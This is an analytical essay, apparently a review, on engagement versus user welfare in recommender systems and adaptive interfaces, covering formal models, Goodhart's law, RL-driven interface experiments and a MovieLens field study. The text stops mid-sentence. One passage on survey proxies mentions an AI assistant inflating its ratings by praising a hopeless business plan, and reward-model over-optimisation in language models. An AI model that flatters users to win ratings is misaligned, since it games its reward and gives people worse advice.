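*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how engagement can rise while value falls. It compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. A kind host who refills it could therefore make things worse. A platform that cares only about its users' happiness could do the same if it infers their happiness from what they do.

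In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Only the reflective self's welfare counts.

- Each item gives the reflective self an average value of *v* for as long as it remains interested. It also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost *W*.
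- Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, and the user then moves on to the next item without making a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.
- The user leaves once the reflective self has had enough and the impulsive self is not hooked.

On average the user views 1/(1 − *q*) items that the reflective self wanted, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) that it didn't. This gives

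items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the second quantity would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app and both quantities are zero. The figures below use *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items on average.

| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
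| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, engagement would climb by half and then collapse as people quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when designers can change only moreishness, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. But long sessions can also come with positive utility. If *p* is zero and *q* rises until the reflective self wants 15 items, utility is 7.5. The average logged session is 15 items both here and at the moreish feed's peak, where utility is zero.

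Real content may be both more moreish and more enjoyable. Suppose *v* equals 1.5 + *p* and the other numbers stay the same. Utility then rises from 5 to about 9.7 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.68, while the average session grows from 10 items to 12. Raising *p* further is another case of over-optimisation, because utility falls and reaches zero when the average session is about 24 items.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the feed with the most engagement is strictly worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen even if the user has no impulsive self. For example, ten short tutorials worth 1.5 each leave the user 5 points ahead, while 20 padded ones worth 1.2 each leave them only 4 points ahead. The user stays for all 20 because they still need the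 answer.

Engagement is a good target under other conditions. If no available content has a moreishness above *a*, and the value of every item lies within *b* of some common level *v*₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2*b* × (items viewed on the best feed) + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.05, *v*₀ is 1.5 and a user views ten items, the loss is at most about 1.1 points. Most of that comes from the first term, because a small shortfall in value recurs with every item. The dispute about engagement therefore depends on what content is available and which direction a platform's changes take, and session lengths don't show either.

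Surveys could help to find out. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction. Checking only whether longer sessions get better ratings would be a mistake. In the feed above with *p* at 0.5, sessions of two or more items have higher utility the longer they last, because a long session usually means that the reflective self stayed interested. But raising *p* to 0.8 would cut average utility from 4 to 1. Comparing users' opinions of differently ranked feeds, as an audit of Twitter did, avoids this mistake.

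Platforms can get other clues without a survey. If sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish. Suggested breaks also help, because they let users decide deliberately whether to continue. Users who are still interested will carry on, while those who were merely hooked will tend to leave.

The model assumes that the user's reflective self correctly forecasts how a visit will go, so utility never drops below what the user would get by staying away. This assumption favours platforms, because people who underestimate how long they will scroll, or who can't leave because all their friends are on the service, lack this protection. Users may also try to steer the algorithm towards their own interests. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses how far ahead they must look to do this, since they may have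 to pass up something appealing now to get better recommendations later. In its model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation and the impulsive self determines for how long.

### Tastes the platform never discovers

Engagement can mislead a platform even when users have no inner conflict. Suppose an app shows two videos per visit and the user watches one or neither. A popular video is worth 1 point to anyone who watches it. One user in ten loves a niche genre. Videos in that genre are worth 10 points to these fans and nothing to anyone else, but the app doesn't know who the fans are.

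With two popular videos on offer, each user watches on 80% of visits. If a niche video replaces one of them, its fans watch it on 95% of visits, while the other users have less choice and watch on 75%.

| Feed | Visits with a view | Average value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular videos for everyone | 80% | 0.80 |
| One popular and one niche video for everyone | 77% | 1.63 |
| The niche video for fans only | 81.5% | 1.67 |

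An app that maximises engagement on the next visit will show everyone two popular videos and lose about half of the attainable value. Engagement barely reflects what the fans are missing, because they already watch something on most visits and each view counts once, whether it is worth 1 point or 10.

Now suppose the app can identify the fans by showing everyone the mixed feed for ten visits and seeing who picks the niche video. Over 20 visits this policy gets a view on 79.25% of visits, so an app that optimises only engagement over that period won't use it. After 30 visits the policy breaks even on engagement. Over 1,000 visits it comes within a tenth of a percentage point of the best possible engagement and within a fraction of a percent of the best possible value, so an app that plans far enough ahead can nearly maximise both.

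This is possible because experimenting loses the platform little engagement and users' choices reveal what they value once they have the option. A popular video appears beside the experimental one, so most people still find something to watch. A longer experiment would not help with moreish content, because the highest level of engagement a platform can sustain there is the one at which the reflective self gets no benefit. It would only locate that level more precisely.

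### Inferring value from return visits

What people do after a session may be more revealing than how long it lasted. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the idea that useful content keeps bringing people back, whereas content that merely hooks them brings them back only for a short while. They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. A user's rate of visits is

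*μ* + Σ [*a*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁*s*) + *a*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂*s*)],

where *μ* is a base rate, the sum runs over past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. A session's impulsive appeal sets *a*₁, the number of further visits it can be expected to trigger directly, and its utility sets *a*₂ in the same way. The decay rates *β*₁ and *β*₂ determine how quickly the two effects fade, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that *β*₁ is larger. In their simulations *β*₁ is 4 and *β*₂ is 1. After one unit of time, 2% of the impulsive effect remains, compared with 37% of the effect of utility. By fitting the formula to a user's visits and what they viewed, a platform can estimate which content has lasting appeal and rank by that alone.

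Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects under certain conditions. One is that the content of a session must not depend on when the user visited before, which is hard to guarantee in a feed that adapts to recent behaviour. Their experiments used artificial data generated by the same model. Ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking by a mixture of the two effects achieved only about half as much when they were even slightly opposed. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the method could not tell them apart. These results show that the method works if people behave as the formula assumes, but they provide no evidence that people do.

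But people also return out of habit. Someone may open an app every morning for years without getting much from it. The method would count those visits as evidence of utility, and the platform would then show more of whatever had formed the habit. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out long-term addictive behaviour, in which people's visits may have little to do with their experience on the platform. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues has the same gap, because in it past consumption doesn't change what users want later.

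*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) does include habits. Its simulated users choose actions by a weighted average of two estimates, one learned by repetition and one worked out by planning ahead. When the recommender maximised engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly settled into addiction-like behaviour, while users who didn't gradually left the platform and did healthier things. In that simulated world, a platform that took returning as a sign of benefit would have been wrong about both groups. The simulation can't show how common such users are, and "addiction-like" here means overusing short-term rewards in a simplified game, not a clinical diagnosis.

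Return visits are still harder than minutes watched to inflate with one gripping video. But a platform that simply maximises daily visits isn't using the method. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it could increase those visits by making each session gripping enough to trigger the next.

### Four ways a proxy fails

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers to almost any failure caused by optimising a proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

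Their "regressional" failure comes from noise. Choosing the highest scores favours items whose scores noise has inflated, so the chosen items are worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and considers this the easiest failure to beat, since a statistician can correct the estimates for it. In the first column of the worked example, the right estimate of a video's value is half its engagement score, but halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction improves a feed only when some scores are noisier than others, as when a clip with 20 views is ranked against one with 20 million.

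An "extremal" failure occurs when a system moves beyond the conditions in which anyone observed the relationship it relies on. A team might find that viewers prefer ten-minute videos to two-minute ones and build a feed that favours three-hour ones. The feed could be terrible even if the original finding was sound. The fitted formula may have been too simple, or the relationship itself may change at some point, as it does when a growing urge to keep watching overtakes growing enjoyment. More data from the old range won't reveal the turning point, so a platform has to move in small steps and measure value again after each one.

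In a "causal" failure, someone raises the measure without raising what used to cause it. Satisfied viewers tend to watch the next episode, but starting it automatically raises views without making viewers more satisfied, so each view becomes weaker evidence of satisfaction. In the two-selves model, autoplay increases moreishness because it gives the reflective self fewer chances to take over. Even an analyst who had measured the correlation between views and satisfaction perfectly before the change would wrongly predict that satisfaction would rise with views.

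The last mechanism, "adversarial" failure, involves other people with aims of their own. Video creators who earn more for longer viewing have a reason to withhold the answer promised in the title until the final minute. The platform may never have wanted such videos, but its reward signal favours them. Viewers act strategically as well. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Such behaviour makes engagement a less accurate record of personal taste, but it need not harm anyone. The paper proves that under some conditions users from a majority can improve recommendations for a minority by engaging with niche items that the system would otherwise overlook.

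These failures can occur together, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a better engagement predictor reduces noise, but it also finds moreish videos more reliably.

### Reported satisfaction is a proxy too

So far users have been assumed to report value accurately. In practice a survey answer is also a sum,

S = V + C,

where C covers everything else that moves the answer, such as mood, politeness, the wording of the question and flattery. The algebra is the same as for engagement. Selecting on S lowers value if C is negatively linked to V and varies enough, and replacing E with S improves matters only if the errors in S are less damaging.

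Noise alone could make predicted survey answers a worse signal than engagement. One platform mentioned earlier found that its predicted survey answers correlated at about 0.2 with real ones. Even if the real answers measured value perfectly, choosing the top 1% of videos by prediction would raise V by only 0.2 × 2.665, or about 0.53, in the normal model. Engagement with independent noise raised it by 1.9. Engagement with the strong negative link lowered it by 0.33, so in that case the weak survey model would be much better. A platform can't know which signal to prefer without evidence about the sign of that link.

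The other three failures apply as well. A reward model trained on ratings of ordinary answers may give far too high a score to unusual ones. Researchers have measured this form of over-optimisation in language models. Designers can raise ratings without improving the service by asking for them just after a purchase arrives or the user wins a game. An AI assistant can do so by praising a hopeless business plan. This is an example of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Sellers and drivers who depend on ratings may plead for five stars.

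Surveys are also hard to interpret if users really have two selves, because it isn't clear which one answers. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a rating given after a session as a noisy estimate of the reflective self's utility, but someone asked in the middle of a gripping video may instead report the impulsive self's enthusiasm. Surveys about individual items can also miss overuse. A person might truthfully rate each of 14 videos as good and still wish they had stopped after ten, because they were never asked what they gave up to keep watching. A more direct test would be to ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against using the difference as a target, because it is zero for a user who never opens the app.

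Average ratings also depend on who is left to answer. Suppose 80 users rate a service 4 out of 5 and 20 rate it 2, for an average of 3.6. If the unhappy 20 leave, the average rises to 4.0 although nobody has become happier. A platform can detect this by tracking the number of users alongside their ratings, or by surveying the people who left.

### When the system changes the report

When a system influences what people like, even an honest, well-timed survey of every user can show ratings rising after a change that users would originally have rated as worse. Suppose a listener rates jazz 4 and pop 3. After a year in which an app plays mostly pop, the listener rates pop 5 and jazz 2. If the app played only jazz at the start and plays only pop now, its average rating has risen from 4 to 5, although by the listener's original tastes it would have fallen from 4 to 3.

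Better measurement can't settle which comparison is right, because nobody has lied or misremembered. The listener may have discovered a love of pop, as people do when friends or teachers introduce them to something new. Or the app may have worn down a taste that was harder to serve. The case for trusting the later rating is stronger if the listener chose to explore, had heard the alternatives, and on reflection is glad of the change. A satisfaction score doesn't record these facts about how the taste changed.

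*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far. Their engagement falls because they are protecting something they value. If a platform interpreted the drop as a failure of its recommendations, it might respond with more persuasive ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate an algorithm whose recommendations alter the user's preferences, and find that optimising its measure further can become harmful even in a very simple setting. Testing on old data can't detect these changes in preference, because a fixed dataset contains reactions from people whom the new algorithm has not yet influenced. To find out whether a system is satisfying its users' existing tastes or producing tastes that are easier to satisfy, researchers would need to record what people wanted beforehand, assign some of them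 to a different system, and follow both groups long enough for preferences to change.

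## Laboratory experiments with interfaces that adapt by reinforcement learning

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can give the same people two versions of a system and ask them about both, which is hard to do on a live platform. They have done this with interfaces that rearrange themselves by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the "agent") learns which actions earn the most reward over time. Some of these interfaces reward the agent for helping users work faster, and others for predicted engagement, sometimes adjusted for what people say they like.

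### States, actions and rewards

The agent starts from a *state*, which describes the current interface and whatever the system knows about the user, such as the clicks from the last session. It then takes an *action*. In the apps that a group at the Universitat Politècnica de València built for its experiments, the agent can arrange items in a list or a grid, change the font size or colour theme, show more or less content, or do nothing. Each action earns a *reward* and leads to a new state. The agent looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of

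Σ *γ*^*t* × *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t*. The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

Choosing *R* is the hard part, because people rarely tell a program whether a new layout helped. An agent that learned by trying layouts on users would also show them many bad ones first. Designers therefore often take the reward from a predictive HCI model, which estimates how users will behave with an interface before they use it. Some of these models are formulas from psychology, such as Fitts' law, which uses a target's size and distance to predict how long it takes to point at it. Developers train others on logs of past use.

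### Planning changes to a menu

*Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Todi, Leiva and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to menus. The agent can move or swap items or whole groups, add or remove a separator, or leave the menu unchanged. The reward is the predicted reduction in the time needed to select an item, with frequently used items counting for more.

To predict that saving, the system simulates three ways of searching a menu. A user may read from the top, skip from group to group looking for a related heading, or go straight to where they remember the item being. The system estimates memory from past clicks:

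activation = Σ (time since click)^(−0.5).

If the user clicked an item one and four time units ago, its activation is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The model divides the time needed to read an unfamiliar item by 1 + activation, so this item takes 40% as long to read as an unfamiliar one. If the item has moved, the simulated user looks in the wrong place, loses a fixed amount of time to surprise, and then searches more slowly.

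An invented example shows why the agent needs to plan ahead. Suppose "Save" gets 60% of clicks and the system could move it to the top, pushing everything else down. A user who reads from the top would find Save 500 milliseconds (ms) sooner and the other items 200 ms later, an average saving of 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 200 = 220 ms. A user who relies on memory would look in the old places and at first lose 300 ms on Save and 200 ms on the rest, an average loss of 260 ms. After one session, this user would know the new positions and also save an average of 220 ms.

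| Search strategy | Saving in the first session | Sum of the savings over four sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from the top | 220 ms | 880 ms |
| Going by memory | −260 ms | 400 ms |

An agent that is set to avoid losses for any user will reject the move if it looks only one session ahead, but accept it if it looks four sessions ahead. Todi and colleagues offer a "conservative" setting of this kind, which scores each change by its benefit to the search strategy that gains least, and penalises losses.

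A 15-item menu with separators allows more than 500 single changes, so the system can't simulate every sequence of changes. Instead it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method also used in programs that play Go. The system picks a promising menu from those it has already examined, makes a new change to it, simulates several more random changes along with the user's clicks, and credits the total reward to every change that led there. It favours changes that have earned high rewards so far but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. After a few hundred rounds, it makes the change with the best average reward. To save time, Todi and colleagues also trained a neural network on simulated results. Planning ten steps ahead took 39 seconds by simulation and about 8 seconds with the network.

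In tests on 96 simulated users, the system reduced predicted selection time in 92.7% of cases using simulation and 89.6% using the network. These predictions came from the same models that supplied the reward, so the results show that the planner can raise its reward but don't establish that it helps real users.

Todi and colleagues therefore also tested 18 people, who made 6,480 selections from 15-item menus. Each person used three kinds of menu. Selections took an average of 2,283 ms with menus that never changed, 2,298 ms with menus that put the most-clicked items first, and 2,162 ms with menus that the planner adapted. The planner's menus were about 5% faster than the fixed ones. This probably understates the benefit, because the menus changed only between blocks of trials and the first of the three blocks came before any change. Still, the simulations might lead one to expect a much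 larger gain. In one simulation, the planner cut the predicted selection time for a deliberately difficult 15-item menu from 13.6 to 7.2 seconds. That menu differed from the ones people used, where selections took little more than two seconds even without adaptation.

The menus sorted by clicks are a small example of a system that correctly inferred which items people wanted but still served them badly. People selected items no faster than when the menu was left unchanged, and they complained that the reordering was confusing and kept them from remembering where things were. Fifteen of the 18 participants noticed the changes, but only two worked out the rule. Selecting items below the top three took 2,799 ms with click sorting, compared with 2,454 ms with the planner.

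These comments came from open-ended interviews. Todi and colleagues didn't use a satisfaction questionnaire, so their experiment can't show whether faster menus were also more satisfying. A shorter selection time also has little in common with the engagement that a feed is designed to increase.

### Predicted engagement as the reward

The Valencia group adopted a reward much closer to a feed's. Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study on Reward Models for UI Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, planned an experiment with three versions of an app:

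- a fixed interface;
- an interface that adapts to raise predicted engagement;
- an interface that adapts to the same prediction combined with human feedback.

They presented the plan as a registered report at ESEM 2023, a software-engineering conference. In a registered report, researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

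The group planned to predict engagement from logged counts of particular events, their relative frequencies, the total number of actions, and task completion time. Participants would then fill out the QUIS for satisfaction and the UES for self-reported engagement. The group also planned to check the predictions against the UES answers. This check is useful because a large number of actions could reflect either interest or confusion.

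Each participant was to use a trip planner, a sports shop and a course manager, with a different version of the interface in each. Six groups covered every possible order of the three versions. This crossover design lets researchers compare each person with themselves, so people who rate everything highly obscure the result less.

One of the five hypotheses, central to the dispute about engagement, concerns whether satisfaction differs between the fixed interface and the one that adapts to predicted engagement alone. The researchers did not predict which interface would be more satisfying. They noted that adaptation can help, but can also misread people's needs, interrupt them, or change things without warning or explanation.

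*A comparative study on reward models for user interface adaptation* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues, 2025, in *Empirical Software Engineering*) compared two adaptive versions of an interface with a fixed one. In a later summary, the group reported that neither adaptive version differed significantly from the fixed interface, although human feedback showed some potential to raise satisfaction and engagement.

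The agent's pursuit of predicted engagement produced no detectable loss of satisfaction, but also no detectable gain in self-reported engagement. If the agent failed to make the apps more engaging, the experiment is weak evidence about how satisfaction would have changed had it succeeded. A small loss of satisfaction could also have gone undetected. The sample was meant to be large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, conventionally 0.5 SD. A sample with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size would have only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.2 SD.

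The group attributes the disappointing result to the feedback, which came entirely from the experimenter. The experimenter's preferences therefore shaped the interface for everyone. A participant who disliked dark themes might have received one because the experimenter liked them.

### One agent for each person

In *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) trained a separate agent for each participant. They recruited 33 master's students in computer science, 15 of whom worked as software developers.

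In the first session, the students watched four-second clips of an interface changing its layout, font size, theme, menu type or amount of content. Half of the 64 clips came from a course manager and half from a trip planner. The students saw the clips in pairs and chose the one they preferred, based on how usable and attractive the interface looked. A sorting procedure selected the pairs so that the students didn't have to compare every clip with every other. Together they made 8,356 comparisons, or about 253 each. Even if both clips in a pair played at once, each student spent about 17 minutes watching them, and gave far more feedback than a platform could expect from ordinary users.

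The researchers then trained each agent for a million steps on a reward with two parts. The main part came from a model that predicted engagement, trained on logs from 25 other people using an online shop. A small neural network trained on the student's own comparisons then adjusted this reward to fit their taste.

In the last session, each student used one app with their personal agent and the other app with a fixed interface. The tasks were to plan a five-day trip on a limited budget and to choose as many useful courses as a separate budget allowed. Half the students began with the adaptive interface and half with the fixed one, and the design paired each interface equally often with each app. After each task, the students filled out the QUIS and the UES.

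| Questionnaire | Adaptive: mean (SD) | Fixed: mean (SD) | Difference (95% interval) | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUIS, 1 to 10 | 6.90 (1.11) | 5.93 (0.79) | 0.97 (0.74 to 1.20) | 1.0 |
| UES, 1 to 5 | 3.41 (0.61) | 3.18 (0.57) | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.41) | 0.4 |

Both differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001 for the QUIS and *p* = 0.016 for the UES). The last column divides each difference by the typical spread of scores, √((SD₁² + SD₂²)/2), to make the two questionnaires comparable. A difference of one SD is large for a change of interface. The UES result is much less certain, since its interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7 SD.

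### What could explain the gain

Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues attribute the improvement over their earlier experiment to personal feedback. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign people to personal feedback or the experimenter's feedback, and the two experiments differed in other ways, including the number of apps. Comparing the two kinds of feedback within one experiment would give stronger evidence.

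The 2025 experiment also had no version that adapted to predicted engagement alone. The students' comparisons might have produced the whole gain, with the engagement model contributing nothing or even making the adaptations worse. The model may well have performed poorly, because it was trained on data from people browsing a shop, while the agents were adapting apps for courses and trips.

Simple customisation might have worked as well as reinforcement learning. The fixed interface took no account of the students' tastes, whereas the adaptive one used hundreds of their choices. A student who prefers large text and a dark theme might have been just as pleased with a settings page. Researchers could test this by adding an interface that they set once to each student's favourite design.

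The questionnaires may also have favoured the adaptive version. The students trained their agents on how usable and attractive the clips looked, and much of the QUIS and 13 of the 31 UES questions cover the same qualities. If the overall UES score is a plain average, a rise of about 0.55 points on those 13 questions alone would account for the 0.23-point gain. This would also fit the larger gain on the QUIS, which is mostly about the interface. Separate scores for focused attention and reward would show whether the students were any more absorbed.

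The students' expectations may also have influenced their ratings. They had already spent a session training the adaptive interface and could easily tell it from the fixed one, so they could probably guess which version the researchers hoped they would prefer. Order may have mattered too. The students who started with the adaptive trip planner gave QUIS ratings 0.88 points higher, across both apps, than those who started with the fixed course manager. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of adaptation. Because the differences between groups were not significant, the researchers concluded that using one version did not affect ratings of the next. But with about eight students in each group, the interval for this difference ran from −0.04 to 1.79, so a sizeable effect remains possible.

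The experiment still shows that an agent trained partly on people's stated preferences can raise satisfaction and self-reported engagement together. The reward used a model of logged behaviour, but the researchers analysed only questionnaires, so the experiment does not show whether logged engagement, such as clicks, rose, fell or stayed the same.

### When preference and performance differ

The Valencia group has also studied whether people prefer the interfaces on which they perform best. In *User experience with adaptive user interfaces* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025), 40 people aged 18 to 64 tried 20 menu designs, one fixed and 19 that highlighted the items a user was likely to want. None of the menus used reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the sessions in 2022, before the experiments with agents, and timed how long people took to select an item while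 a headset recorded their brain activity. Some of the adaptive menus did significantly better than the fixed one and others did significantly worse, so we can't tell much about whether a design will help just from knowing that it is adaptive.

The preferences came from an earlier survey of a larger group. The most popular menu, which greyed out the less likely items, had a preference score of 74%, compared with 50% for the fixed menu and 10% for a menu with rotating items. People generally liked menus that kept items in their usual places and disliked unusual shapes and movement. This matches the complaints about reordering in Todi and colleagues' experiment.

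Because the two groups contained different people, the study can compare a menu's average popularity with its average performance, but it can't show whether individuals work faster with their own favourites. With only 20 menus, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The study's "engagement" also differs from both logged and self-reported engagement, because the researchers calculated it from brain waves. They relied partly on a frequency band that, as Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues point out, can also indicate stress or frustration when activity is very high.

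Earlier work that they review shows more clearly that people may prefer an interface that is not the fastest. Findlater and McGrenere compared a fixed menu, a menu that adapted automatically, and one that users could customise. The fixed menu was the fastest, but most people preferred the customisable one. An agent rewarded only for speed would have chosen against the majority's wishes. Whether that choice would have been wrong depends on how much slower the preferred menu is and what people gain from having control.

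### The missing experiment

To test whether pursuing engagement lowers satisfaction, researchers would need at least three versions of the same system: a fixed one, one that learns only from logged engagement, and one that learns only from reported satisfaction. They would assign people to versions at random and collect logs and questionnaires from everyone. They would use the logs to check whether the version that learns from engagement had raised it, because if it hadn't, steady satisfaction would be very weak evidence that pursuing engagement does no harm.

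Experiments should also test the engagement agent after different amounts of training, for example 10,000, 100,000 and a million steps. If satisfaction rose at first and then fell with further training while logged engagement kept rising, that would be direct evidence of over-optimisation.

Participants in the Valencia experiments had a task to complete, so the time they spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted to stay. A better test would let people use the system at home for several weeks and stop whenever they liked. It would ask them how satisfied they were and how long they had meant to stay, and would include those who quit in the survey.

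If each person uses only one version, an experiment needs nearly 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a satisfaction difference of 0.2 SD. In the 2025 experiment, differences between individuals accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction that remained after allowing for the version, the app and the group. If that held here, about 95 people would be enough if each used both versions. But a few weeks with one system may change what people want from the next, and having the same people use both would then give a misleading answer. For a test of changing tastes, the larger experiment would be worth the expense.

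Such a test should also let the agent control more than fonts and layouts. In the two-selves model, maximising engagement does little harm when nothing on offer strongly tempts users to keep going, and a well-chosen layout seems unlikely to do that. An agent that could also turn on autoplay, send notifications or choose the next video would have far more opportunity to raise engagement against the user's interests.

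## Independent field studies: MovieLens and Twitter

People use live services for their own reasons and leave when they like, but outside researchers can rarely run experiments on these services because companies control the ranking. Two academic groups found ways around this. One had access to MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, and ran an experiment on it in 2017. The other collected tweets from users' own Twitter feeds in February 2023 and asked the users about each one.

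### Ratings or actions as the target

MovieLens provides information about films, lets people rate them out of five stars, and recommends others. It doesn't stream anything, so more time on the site means more browsing and rating, not more watching. *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment launched there on 8 February 2017 and analysed on 27 August. The site invited visitors to try a new recommender and randomly assigned each person who accepted to one of six. The analysis covers 1,508 people, about 250 per recommender, and follows each for a month. They could return to their old recommender at any time, and 18.5% did.

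The front page showed eight recommendations, and a "see more" link led to "explore" pages with 24 films each. The researchers counted three actions as positive: rating a film 4 or higher, opening its details, and adding it to a wishlist. They counted rating a film 3.5 or lower and clicking "not interested" as negative.

Two of the recommenders used the same algorithm, matrix factorisation, but learned to predict different things. The algorithm gives each film a score for each user:

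score = *b*₀ + *b*(user) + *b*(film) + Σ *u*ₖ*v*ₖ.

Here *b*₀ is an overall average, and the next two terms allow for generous users and widely liked films. The sum runs over 30 traits that the algorithm learns from the data, where *u*ₖ is how much the user likes a trait and *v*ₖ is how much of it the film has. One recommender learned to make the score match people's star ratings. The other converted the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and learned to predict whether the user would take a positive action.

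This is close to comparing stated opinions with engagement, but a high rating counts as a positive action, so the recommender trained on actions also learned partly from opinions.

| What the recommender learned from or aimed at | Explore pages per user | Front-page views with a positive action | Front-page views with a negative action | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratings | 41.8 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 2.89 |
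| Predicted actions | 72.6 | 14.7% | 5.2% | 3.03 |
| Blend of both predictions | 48.4 | 13.3% | 4.9% | 3.00 |
| Blend, plus the film's age and popularity | 63.8 | 12.5% | 4.7% | 2.78 |
| The four-part blend, adjusted to each user | 41.4 | 14.0% | 6.1% | 3.17 |
| Return within a week | 35.2 | 10.1% | 4.1% | 2.62 |

People with the action-trained recommender opened 74% more explore pages than people with the rating-trained one. On a visit to the front page, they were twice as likely to take a positive action and 2.6 times as likely to take a negative one. Engagement rose within visits, but they did not visit the site significantly more often, and the number of visits is closer to what a company means by retention.

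Zhao and colleagues regard the extra negative actions as a side effect of learning from actions, which are a noisier sign of taste than ratings. That may be true, but a low rating on MovieLens isn't always a complaint. Rating films is the main thing people do there, and someone who gives a film three stars may have seen it years ago and enjoy keeping a record. A recommender that shows more films people have already seen could increase high and low ratings alike.

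### Browsing and satisfaction

The action-trained recommender produced more engagement, and users' answers showed no detectable harm. Their satisfaction was slightly higher with it, at 3.03 against 2.89, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also thought it balanced new and old films better, and that difference was significant.

Across users, however, more browsing was associated with lower satisfaction. After controlling for other activity, users who opened twice as many explore pages had about 27% lower odds of giving a higher satisfaction rating. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against optimising only for actions.

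The randomised comparison gives little support to that warning. If browsing itself lowered satisfaction at the rate found across users, the 74% increase in browsing would have cut the odds of a higher rating by about 22%. Instead, the odds were 29% higher with the action-trained recommender, although chance could easily explain a difference of that size. The correlation more likely arises because people who can't find anything they want keep looking. In that case, dissatisfaction leads to browsing, and a recommender that encourages more browsing need not make anyone less satisfied.

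The survey was too small to reliably detect small differences in satisfaction. Each question had only about 60 answers per recommender, so the difference between two recommenders had a margin of error of about ±0.36 SD. The researchers also used a strict significance threshold because they compared many outcomes. With that threshold and so few answers, they had only about a 5% chance of detecting a satisfaction difference of 0.2 SD. The experiment is much more informative about clicks, which it recorded for everyone.

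The people who answered may also have been unrepresentative of users. The site prompted users to take the survey while they were on an explore page, so it mostly missed those who found a film on the front page and left, who may have been among the most satisfied. Each recommender also influenced who saw the prompt, since it affected how many people went on to explore.

### Blended signals and return visits

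Three of the recommenders combined predictions using a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses what to show, observes the response and adjusts its choices as it goes. The simplest version scored each film as

*θ*₁ × predicted rating + *θ*₂ × predicted action.

The system first converted both predictions into percentiles to put them on the same scale. After each page of recommendations, it updated the two weights to better predict positive actions.

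This blend produced nearly as many positive actions as the action-trained recommender, but its users opened only 48.4 explore pages, not significantly more than users of the rating-trained one. Zhao and colleagues present it as a way to get engagement without the extra browsing. Whether users benefited is unclear, because satisfaction was almost the same in all three groups. When the researchers added each film's age and popularity to the formula, browsing went back up to 63.8 pages and average satisfaction fell to 2.78.

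None of the six recommenders was rewarded for satisfaction with the recommendations. The blend used ratings as an input, but its reward was a positive action. If predicted ratings had been useless for predicting actions, the algorithm would have learned to give them no weight, however well they reflected what people thought of the films. Adding a satisfaction signal as an input is therefore much weaker than adding it to the reward.

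The last recommender aimed at return visits, which Agarwal and colleagues later proposed as a source of evidence about lasting value. It used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward from each choice:

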